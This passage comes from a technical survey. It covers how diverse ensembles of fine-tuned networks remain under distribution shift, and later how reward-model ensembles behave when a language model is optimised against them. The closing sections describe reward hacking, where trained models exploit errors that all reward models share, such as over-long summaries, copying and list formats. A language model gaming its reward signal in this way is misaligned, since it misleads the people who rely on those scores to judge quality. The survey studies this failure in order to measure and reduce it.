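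An advantage of staying in one basin is that one can average the networks' weights into a single network, called a model soup. Averaging ordinary same-checkpoint members did not improve on one network, but averaging StarSSE members did, and on corrupted images the StarSSE soup beat the same-checkpoint ensemble by a considerable margin. A user who wants one robust classifier may prefer this soup, but it gives only one set of predictions, so there are no separate members to compare.

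### Diversity from pretraining

Mustafa and colleagues instead looked for diversity before fine-tuning begins. They used 19 image classification tasks with only 1,000 training images each, too few to train a competitive network from scratch. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, and also had 15 such networks pretrained on the same data from different random weights. For each task they fine-tuned up to 60 candidates and built an ensemble of up to 15 by repeatedly adding the candidate that most improved the combined prediction on held-out images.

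One fine-tuned network averaged 70.6% accuracy over the 19 tasks. Ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint with only the seed varied averaged 74.9%, and varying the training settings raised this to 75.6%. Ensembles drawn from the 15 separately pretrained networks averaged 76.5%, so one checkpoint was enough for most of the gain over a single network. Separate pretraining helped mainly on ordinary photographs, where accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.3%. On specialised images, such as medical scans, it rose only from 85.9% to 86.2%.

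They also tried "experts", networks pretrained on different slices of the data. They had 244 of these from JFT-300M and ranked them for each new task with a test that needs little compute. It passes the task's training images through each pretrained network and checks how often an image's nearest neighbours in that network's features have the same label as the image. They fine-tuned only the 15 best. Expert ensembles averaged 76.4%, practically the same as ensembles of separately pretrained networks.

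Mustafa and colleagues made most of these experts by taking a network already trained on all the data and training it for two more passes over one slice of it. Although these experts share an ancestor, their ensembles were about as good as those whose members had no common ancestor. Snapshot ensembling may have failed where this method worked because of the amount of data, since an expert drifts from its ancestor while learning from a slice of a very large dataset, whereas a snapshot member drifts while memorising a small one.

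Expert ensembles also did better under shift. Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on ImageNet and compared them with ensembles made from one pretrained network using varied training settings. The experts were slightly ahead on ordinary ImageNet images and ahead by an average of 2.2 points on altered and re-collected versions. This agrees with the earlier evidence that what a model learned from matters more than its architecture. However, the experts shared a common ancestor, so the comparison does not measure the effect of separate checkpoints. It also does not measure how often the members failed together.

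### Cheap ensembles from one pretrained model

Most users can't pretrain several large models, so recent work has tried to build ensembles from a single one. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) split weight matrices into a set of directions and a strength for each, called its singular value. They freeze the directions and give each ensemble member its own copy of the strengths, changed at random by about 1% before training. Each member also has its own final layer and its own small offsets. The extra members add less than about 1% to the model's size, but each still needs a full pass to make a prediction.

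With a small vision transformer pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, an ensemble of four such members was 85.6% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.4% for an ordinary deep ensemble. The deep ensemble's members apparently start from the same DINO weights too, so neither ensemble combines separate checkpoints. How much the method gains depends on the quality of the starting weights. With random ones, it did worse than every other method compared.

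Turkoglu and colleagues then measured disagreement by mutual information on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, whose classes the networks had not learned.

| Ensemble | Mutual information, CIFAR-100 | Mutual information, CIFAR-10 | Ratio | AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value ensemble | 0.007 | 0.026 | 3.4 | 82.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.354 | 3.2 | 82.5% |

Disagreement rose by about the same factor in both ensembles and detected unfamiliar images equally well. These figures come from a single run, so the differences in the last two columns mean little. However, the level of disagreement was much lower in the singular value ensemble. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, uses mutual information to limit how far members' predictions can differ from the ensemble's on average. In the singular value ensemble, that limit is about 6% of the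 probability moved between classes on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10. For the deep ensemble, the limits are 23% and 42%.

An ensemble can rank images well by how unfamiliar they are even if its members make almost the same predictions. That ranking is enough to detect unfamiliar images. But a member can serve as a backup for another only if it gives a different answer when the other is wrong, and members this similar will rarely do so.

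As in the snapshot experiments, forcing the members further apart raised mutual information and lowered accuracy. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, starting changes of 1% gave an accuracy of 94.8% and a mutual information of 0.039, changes of 5% gave 91.8% and 0.065, and changes of 10% gave 76.3% and 0.106.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to make ensemble members with little compute. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. In *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026), the members are corrections saved at successive points of one training run, as in snapshot ensembling. The task is to label every pixel in photographs of crops. Farag, Hoxha and colleagues measured accuracy by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. They simulated changes in field conditions by corrupting the test images, for example by changing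 the brightness.

On photographs of sweet peppers, the LoRA ensemble using the Mask2Former network design reached an overlap of 69% on clean images and 46% on corrupted ones. A snapshot ensemble that retrained all the weights was about equally accurate, at 70% and 46%, but its confidence matched its accuracy significantly better on both clean and corrupted images. With another design, on photographs of cauliflowers, the LoRA ensemble was better calibrated under corruption. Farag and colleagues attribute the modest effect of ensembling to limited diversity, since the members share their architecture, starting weights and image alterations. Giving each member differently rotated and flipped training images made the LoRA ensemble more accurate and better calibrated under corruption.

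Their most informative test of dataset shift used ensembles trained on sweet peppers. It measured how well each ensemble separated sweet peppers from tomatoes, which look similar, and from cauliflowers photographed from the air. The table gives the AUROC for whole images.

| Ensemble and score | Tomatoes | Cauliflowers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, disagreement | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| LoRA, entropy of the averaged prediction | 89.2% | 99.8% |
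| All weights retrained, disagreement | 88.8% | 78.9% |
| All weights retrained, entropy of the averaged prediction | 83.4% | 92.8% |

Disagreement was the better signal for the mild change of crop but the worse one for the drastic change, where disagreement among the LoRA members was not much better than guessing (with a spread of 21 points over five runs). Xia and Bouganis's explanation may also apply here, if very strange images make every member unsure.

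With these newer methods, same-checkpoint ensembles need fewer computing resources and are often better calibrated. Neither study compared them with ensembles built from separate checkpoints, though, so they don't change that comparison. Turkoglu and colleagues warn that their method can inherit spurious correlations from the pretrained model because it keeps the pretrained directions. Every member then starts with the same correlations, which matters more for backups than for averaging.

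## Which fine-tuning differences survive off-distribution

Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint keep some diversity on corrupted images. A new seed changes several things at once, including the order of the training images and the starting weights of the final layer. These differences may not matter equally, because two members can see the data in different orders and still respond the same way to an unfamiliar input. This section mainly compares the members' agreement with their accuracy. Joint failure rates show how a mismatch between the two affects the use of one member as a backup for another.

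### One difference at a time

Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, fine-tuned three groups of copies of one pretrained model. Apart from training length, the copies in each group differed in only one way. In the first group, each copy started with its own random weights in the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. In the second, the copies saw the same data in different orders, and in the third, each trained on its own random 10% of the data. Training length varied within each group so that the copies covered a range of accuracies and a line could be fitted through them.

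The image experiments mostly used linear probing, which trains only the output layer of a frozen pretrained network, in this case a version of CLIP. The text experiments fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, in 450 runs. Some runs trained on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by marking words in a passage, and others on MNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The shifted tests were CIFAR-10-C for images, SQuAD-style questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, and SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs.

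### Why agreement must fall with accuracy

Baek and colleagues used the agreement line to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels. This works only if agreement and accuracy respond to the shift in the same way. If two members agree as often on shifted data as on familiar data, the agreement line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and the user concludes that accuracy has not fallen, even if the members now make many more errors.

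The snow example from the section on architectures shows the size of this mistake. Two networks are 95% accurate on familiar images, agree on 95% of them, and are 83.3% accurate on snowy images. The table compares what happens if agreement falls along the fitted line with a hypothetical case in which it does not fall.

| | Familiar images | Snowy images, agreement falls | Snowy images, agreement stays |
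|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Raw disagreement | 5.0% | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| Error-normalised disagreement | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Joint failure rate | at least 2.5% | at least 8.7% | at least 14.2% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | | 84.0% | 95.0% |

In the last column, diversity has fallen sharply relative to error. The second network can correct at most 15% of the first one's errors, down from at most 50% on familiar images. Raw disagreement has not changed, so a user monitoring it would see nothing unusual.

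### Random output layers keep the match

Saxena and colleagues found a pattern close to the last column when fine-tuning runs differed only in data order or data subset. Accuracies before and after the shift lay on a straight line, but the agreement line was much steeper and close to the diagonal, where agreement doesn't change. When the output layers started from different random weights, the two lines matched.

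The table gives the average error of the estimated off-distribution performance, as a percentage of the true value. For example, an estimate of 69% for a model that is actually 60% accurate has an error of 15%. The question-answering tests use F1, a score for the overlap between two answers, instead of accuracy.

| What differed between members | CIFAR-10-C (CLIP) | Amazon reviews (GPT-2) | Reddit posts (GPT-2) | SNLI (OPT) |
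|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random output layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The 14.6% is an average over 19 corruptions, and most of it seems to come from four of them (three kinds of noise and one of blur). In a separate comparison, the errors on these four ranged from 37% to 66%, while the other corruptions averaged 5.4%. The agreement line also fit these four poorly, so a user could have detected without labels that the estimates were unreliable.

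The advantage of random output layers is much less consistent outside linear probing of images. When Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, the error was 29.4% with random output layers, 33.6% with different subsets and 70.0% with different orders. When they probed a frozen GPT-2 Medium on SNLI, the error was 5.3% with different subsets and 5.9% with random output layers. When GPT-2 wrote its answers freely instead of marking them in a passage, all three kinds of difference were enough for the lines to match. Random output layers were still the best choice, or within two percentage points of it, in every comparison.

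### Why the starting weights might matter

Saxena and colleagues give no theory for this result, but linear probing suggests a mechanism. An output layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature on the training images, so if a feature is zero on every training image, its weight keeps its starting value.

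Now suppose a corruption makes this feature large. Members that started from the same output layer all have the same weight on it, whatever order or subset of the data they were trained on, so it pushes all their answers in the same direction. It pushes members whose output layers started from different random weights in different directions, so they disagree. On familiar images the feature is zero, so the second group agrees as much as the first.

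In a real network the feature would be small on the training images instead of zero, so a short run would barely change its weight and a long run would slowly correct it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that two linear classifiers fine-tuned on the same data converge to similar solutions and have negligible diversity. This seems to contradict Saxena and colleagues, but the slow correction would explain it. Differences in starting weights should matter most when training is light.

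When networks are trained from scratch, their agreement and accuracy lines can match without random output layers. Saxena and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes through the data, again varying one factor at a time, and tested them on snowy images. The two lines matched regardless of which factor varied. Long training with large steps moves every weight far from its starting point, which lets small differences in the data or its order grow. A fine-tuned network stays close to its checkpoint, so the pretrained features largely determine how it responds to an unfamiliar input.

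### A match is not the same as high diversity

Members can lie on the agreement line and still be of little use as backups, because the line describes how agreement changes, not how high it started. If the two networks in the snow example agreed on 99% of familiar images, the line would predict 93.5% agreement on snowy ones. Both would then be wrong on at least 13.5% of snowy images, and the second could correct at most 19% of the first one's errors.

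The same caution applies to models with different pretraining. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned 11 language models, ranging from OPT-125M to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, whose developers had pretrained them on different mixtures of text. All the models fell on one accuracy line, and pairs of them fell on a matching agreement line. Vision models with different pretraining, by contrast, often agree too little or lose different amounts of accuracy under the same shift. Estimates based on the language models, with random output layers as well, were off by 3.6% on both the Amazon and Reddit questions and by 2.9% on SNLI.

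Saxena and colleagues suspect that the language models' pretraining texts were more alike than the image collections used to train vision models. The relation between performance on familiar and shifted inputs also depended on fine-tuning. It was weak across successive checkpoints of OLMo, another 7-billion-weight model, when they tested the checkpoints without fine-tuning them.

### A hundred copies of BERT

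An earlier experiment on language models seems to show the opposite of collapse. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, on MNLI, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of its examples.

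The copies' errors on this test overlapped heavily. Each copy was wrong on about 16% of examples, and two copies were both wrong on at least 12%, compared with 2.5% if their errors were independent. All 100 copies were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples (5.4%), although some of those may be mislabeled.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a stress test built to expose three shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. From "The doctor visited the lawyer", a model with this shortcut would conclude that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table covers examples for which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%, since there are only two possible answers. The last column follows from the mean accuracy, since two members that are each wrong on 72% of examples must be wrong together on at least 44%.

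| HANS examples on which a shortcut fails | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Joint failure rate, average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in a new arrangement | 5% | 55% | 28% | at least 44% |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | at least 62% |
| of these, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% | at least 98% |
| Second sentence is an unbroken piece of the first | 1% | 14% | 5% | at least 90% |

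The copies' diversity survived only on certain kinds of sentence. The best and worst copies on the first row disagree on at least half of the examples, far more than on the ordinary test. But every copy failed almost completely on passive sentences, so a hundred copies would give no more protection there than one.

Adding more copies and taking a vote would not help much on the first row either, because most copies err on most of these examples. Someone who wants a backup would benefit most from finding the few copies that handle them well. The ordinary test cannot identify those copies, since all the copies score within 1.2 points of one another on it.

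### Why the two results differ

The two results are compatible, partly because McCoy and colleagues changed the data order together with the output layer, the one source of difference that Saxena and colleagues found to be reliable. McCoy's experiment therefore can't show whether data order alone would have produced the same spread.

The amount of training probably matters too. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned their question-answering models with very small steps, and observe that the source of the difference matters less as the pretrained weights move further from where they started. The BERT copies may have moved far enough to reach different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who grouped McCoy and colleagues' copies by whether they lay in the same low-loss region of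 weight space. This grouping almost exactly separated the copies that used syntax from those that relied on shared words. Fine-tuning from one checkpoint can therefore lead to more than one region, unlike in the image experiments of the previous section.

Saxena and colleagues also mostly used a different kind of shift, where models' accuracy on the new data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data. The BERT copies break this pattern, as their accuracies spanned 1.2 points on MNLI but 50 on HANS. MNLI contains few examples that penalise a model for ignoring word order, and chance in fine-tuning seems to have determined how much each copy ignored it. A user can't expect agreement between models to predict accuracy on a test like HANS, and it also failed to do so on the Camelyon17 tissue images.

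An experiment could settle this by fine-tuning BERT repeatedly, varying only the output layer's starting weights or only the data order, and then testing on HANS. If data order alone reproduced the spread, the main causes would be the kind of shift and the amount of training, rather than the starting weights.

### The model before and after fine-tuning

If a pretrained model can already do the task, an ensemble can also pair the model before fine-tuning with the model after it. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning (zero-shot) by choosing the caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", that best matches the image. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted datasets: new photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in unusual scenes, and photographs that an older network had misclassified.

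| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Zero-shot and fine-tuned output layers, averaged | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights, averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning all the weights gained almost 10 points on ImageNet and lost about 5 on the shifted sets. The fourth row averages two output layers on one frozen network, which has the same effect as averaging their outputs, so it is an ordinary two-member ensemble. It beat both members on the shifted sets. The last row is a single network with averaged weights, like the model soups in the previous section.

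Wortsman and colleagues measured diversity by counting the images on which the two classifiers disagree and one of them is right. By this measure, the zero-shot model and the one with a fine-tuned output layer were more diverse than two output layers trained on different random halves of ImageNet, on both familiar and shifted images. The zero-shot model was also more confident than the fine-tuned one on most of the shifted sets, but less confident on ImageNet. An average of the two therefore leans towards whichever model is better suited to the image.

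The strongest evidence for using the zero-shot model as a backup comes from photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. The zero-shot model classifies 77.7% of these correctly, and the fully fine-tuned model 65.4%. So on at least 12.3% of the photographs, the zero-shot model must be right and the fine-tuned model wrong, which means it corrects at least about 36% of the fine-tuned model's errors. On a different dataset, corrupted CIFAR-100 images, two classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint could correct at most about 30% of each other's errors.

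Fine-tuning settings can also create differences that appear mainly under shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of CLIP for ten passes through the data at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points on shifted images. Varying the learning rate may therefore produce more useful ensemble members than varying the data order, although the weaker member might only add errors.

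*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a fine-tuned language model with its pretrained version. The combination scored 5.99 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 5.83 for the fine-tuned model alone, and gained 0.16 and 0.02 points on two multiple-choice tests. These small gains suggest that results from CLIP may not fully carry over to language models. The experiment doesn't measure how often the two models fail together.

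### Ensembles under real shifts

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested whether ensembles of fine-tuned networks help under shifts that arise in real use. Their image tasks included the camera-trap photographs and satellite images from the section on architectures. The members of each ensemble started from the same checkpoint but with different last layers. The ensembles were much more accurate than single networks on the shifted images, and better calibrated.

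By contrast, ensembles were no more accurate than single models on either text task, and almost never better calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to recognise toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They measured accuracy on the group of comments that the model handled worst and, for reviews by new reviewers, the accuracy for a reviewer near the bottom of the range.

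Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members of the text ensembles started close together and converged to the same solution. They doubt that shorter training caused this, because the toxic-comment models received 84,000 updates and the camera-trap models 97,000. But the image members also started close together, so a close start does not explain why only the text members would fail to separate. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT did separate on HANS, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that their own result may be specific to DistilBERT.

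Alternatively, the text members may have differed in ways that did not improve the averaged prediction. Seligmann and colleagues reported how well the combined prediction did, but not how often members disagreed or failed together, so their result is only indirect evidence of collapse.

Seligmann and colleagues also tested a method that pushes the members' weights apart during training. On the image tasks it was no more accurate than a single network, and they think it pushed members away from the good pretrained solution. This explanation fits the earlier finding that snapshot ensembles lost accuracy when they left the region around their checkpoint. On the text tasks, the most accurate methods learned a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer.

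### What later studies add

Saxena and colleagues' largest models date from 2023, and later studies have examined parts of the question but have not repeated their comparison. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five random seeds on 13 language tasks. They report how often two models agree and how often both are right. For two-class tasks, subtracting the second rate from the first gives the rate at which both are wrong.

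On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, the models erred on 15.0% of items and failed together on 12.3%, so a second seed could correct only 17% of the first one's errors. On COPA, where a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, they erred on 26.8% and failed together on 10.6%, so a second seed could correct 60%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small training sets or harder tasks make some results more sensitive to the seed. These tests are in-distribution, so they measure the members' diversity before a shift but not whether it survives one.

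Seeds also change behaviour that fine-tuning did not target. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned language models on ordinary instruction data and then scored how harmful their responses were on a safety test. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed. But fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful than its base model, and the seed affected only the size of the increase.

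*POETS* (2026) studies ensembles of language models that share a base and differ in small trained corrections. It identifies the training data as a key source of diversity. Each member is trained with random weights on the examples, and removing this weighting made the ensemble less diverse. Larger corrections made it more diverse. The finding about training data appears to conflict with the weak effect of data subsets in Saxena and colleagues' work, but the *POETS* experiments did not test members on shifted data.

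Separate pretraining runs may also produce lasting differences. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of language models pretrained from different seeds. Their agreement settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, the models would give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested whether differences from pretraining survive fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small transformers from different seeds on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to compute an angle between four cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, while the shifted test mixed the two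 groups.

The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and their median accuracy on the familiar version of the task was 89%, but their accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different data orders each, accuracy varied much less with data order than with pretraining seed, except for models on the boundary between failing and succeeding. This agrees with Saxena and colleagues' finding that data order alone adds little diversity under shift.

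To find the cause, Yang and Park trained a poor model to imitate the internal representation of a good one before and during fine-tuning. This raised accuracy on the mixed groups to 28%, whereas imitating the good model's outputs left it at about the level of a failing model. Models that behave much alike before fine-tuning can therefore still differ in what they are able to learn from it. Yang and Park also transferred some of this ability to learn between small Pythia language models pretrained with different seeds.

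Most of these models were not good backups, even though they were pretrained separately. Of the 278 models, 216 performed no better on the mixed groups than Yang and Park's threshold for failure. Two models picked at random would both be among those 216 about 60% of the time, so a user would still need labelled examples of the shift to find one that works.

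## Reward models under optimisation

When developers optimise a language model for high scores from a reward model, its responses move towards whatever the reward model overrates. The studies in this section measure diversity mainly by how often reward models rank responses in the same order or choose the same response. Few of them can report a joint failure rate, because nobody knows the true quality of most responses. Most evidence of shared errors comes from the responses that optimisation produces.

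### Training and using a reward model

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. Developers fine-tune it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses and a person's choice between them. The standard method assumes that a person prefers response B to response A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B))),

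where r is the score. A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, an unchanged language model writes n responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty lets the responses differ more from that model's.

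Both methods feed the reward model responses unlike those it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this shift to the feedback loops that arise when analysts choose their next step using data they have already examined. Researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising but people judge the responses to be no better, or even worse. Typical signs are repetitive or overly long answers.

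### Why selection favours errors

High-scoring responses tend to be both better than average and overrated, even when the reward model's average error is zero. For example, if a response's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an expected score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error.

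Averaging several reward models reduces this error to the extent that their errors differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study this for panels of judges, a term that covers reward models and language models prompted to grade responses. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

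The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second approaches ρσ². In their tests, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The table applies this correlation to the example above. Disagreement here means the expected variance of the judges' scores for one response.

| Judges choosing the best of 16 | Quality of the chosen response | Error in its score | Disagreement |
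|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.25 | 1.25 | none |
| Four, independent errors | 1.58 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Four, errors correlated at 0.56 | 1.37 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited number, errors correlated at 0.56 | 1.42 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The four correlated judges disagree less than the independent ones but overrate the chosen response by more than twice as much. Adding more correlated judges barely reduces this error.

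The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab used another learned judge to estimate true quality, and they prove that random noise in such an estimate looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

### Twenty-five reward models that score alike

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of how pretraining affects reward-model diversity. The team pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). The five differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. The team then fine-tuned each model five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

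The first task, TL;DR, is to summarise Reddit posts, and the second, Helpfulness, is to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant. The reward models for both learned from human preferences. The third task, XSum/NLI, is to write news summaries that are consistent with the article, and its reward models learned from pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other.

The 25 models in each group were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training source, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points for any task and size. At the largest size, their mean accuracy was 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI. As with underspecified image classifiers, similar scores on held-out data did not mean the models would behave similarly on new inputs.

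### Disagreement during selection and training

Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models choose from the same candidates to see the effect of best-of-n selection. The table shows how often both models in a pair chose the same candidate out of 16. Random choices would match 6% of the time.

| Size of the reward models | TL;DR, same checkpoint | TL;DR, separate checkpoints | Helpfulness, same checkpoint | Helpfulness, separate checkpoints |
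|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models with separate pretraining made different choices more than half the time at every size. Different choices can be equally good, so the scores are better evidence of error. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a random one. The difference was 1.96 points under models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint and 1.68 points under models from other checkpoints.

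So about a quarter of the gain did not appear in the scores of models with separate pretraining. That share was also about a quarter when the model chose between only two summaries, but the gap grew from 0.15 points with two summaries to 0.53 with more. A second reward model from the same checkpoint would have missed more than half of this gap, which makes it a poor check on the first.

Reinforcement learning moved the responses further. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the language model and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. It was substantially lower between reward models that were pretrained separately. Some of the fall might have occurred because the five summaries became more alike and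 so harder to rank. The rank correlation alone can't separate this effect from growing disagreement about quality.

### Gains from the two kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, either all from one checkpoint or each from a separate one, and combined the scores in four ways. Two of these, the mean and the median, treat high and low scores alike. The other two, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, are conservative because they lower the score of a response when members disagree on it.

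Adding the same number to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt leaves its preferences unchanged, so two members could agree on every ranking while one always scored five points lower. The minimum of their scores would then always be that member's. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

The table shows results for best-of-n selection with the largest reward models. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response above one from the starting model.

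| Ensemble and rule | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same checkpoint, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same checkpoint, median | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Same checkpoint, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Same checkpoint, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Separate checkpoints, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate checkpoints, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
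| Separate checkpoints, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Separate checkpoints, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat a single model, and ensembles built from separate checkpoints beat those built from a shared one under every rule for combining scores. On TL;DR, the choice of checkpoints mattered more than the rule. The plain mean was the best rule in this comparison, though conservative rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on TL;DR.

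In reinforcement learning, the benefit of separate checkpoints was clearest when the penalty was weak. The next table shows how the larger T5 model scored TL;DR summaries from the language model trained with reward models of 770 million weights. The two columns differ only in the strength of the penalty.

| Ensemble and rule | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.51 | 1.43 |
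| Same checkpoint, mean | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Same checkpoint, median | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| Same checkpoint, mean minus standard deviation | 1.53 | 1.58 |
| Separate checkpoints, mean | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Separate checkpoints, median | 1.90 | 2.01 |
| Separate checkpoints, mean minus standard deviation | 1.71 | 2.02 |

Weakening the penalty made the summaries worse with a single reward model and with two of the three same-checkpoint ensembles. With separate checkpoints, the summaries kept improving, except with the smallest reward models, where they also got worse.

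The larger T5 model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data, compare responses. Like the T5 model, PaLM 2 favoured ensembles over single reward models, but its comparisons revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the language model being trained moved further from its starting point. On XSum/NLI, however, ensembles helped little, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models there found the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

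### The errors that members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then found that about half of the trained language models' answers in the Helpfulness task used a list format, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. This happened with the ensemble of separately pretrained models and with three of its five members, so averaging may not remove an error that most members share.

On TL;DR, the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest stretch of text that a summary shared with the original post. On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers for every member.

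The preference data explain some of these changes better than others. People preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training greatly amplified both. But lists were about as common among the rejected answers in the Helpfulness data as among the preferred ones, so it is unclear where the tendency to write lists came from. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way on responses far from their training data.

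An example shows why optimising against an ensemble produces these errors in particular. Suppose one of five members overrates one flaw by one point and the other four score it correctly, while all five overrate a second flaw by one point.

| Extra reward for the flaw | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member overrates it | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
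| All five overrate it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training against the ensemble gives the language model little or no reason to produce a flaw that the members disagree about, but it gives a full point of reward for a flaw that every member rewards. The conservative rules remove more errors of the first kind than the mean does, but they can't remove the second kind because the members don't disagree about it.

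As training went on, the reward models disagreed more overall, while the responses moved towards features that the models overrated together. Judging by average disagreement across all responses, the ensemble would seem to have stayed diverse under the shift, but its members disagreed least where an independent judgement would have been most useful.

This can't be detected from the score either. The ensemble that doubled the length of the summaries, the separate-checkpoint mean at a penalty of 0.01, has the highest score in the table of reinforcement learning results. The larger T5 model may have scored long summaries highly too.

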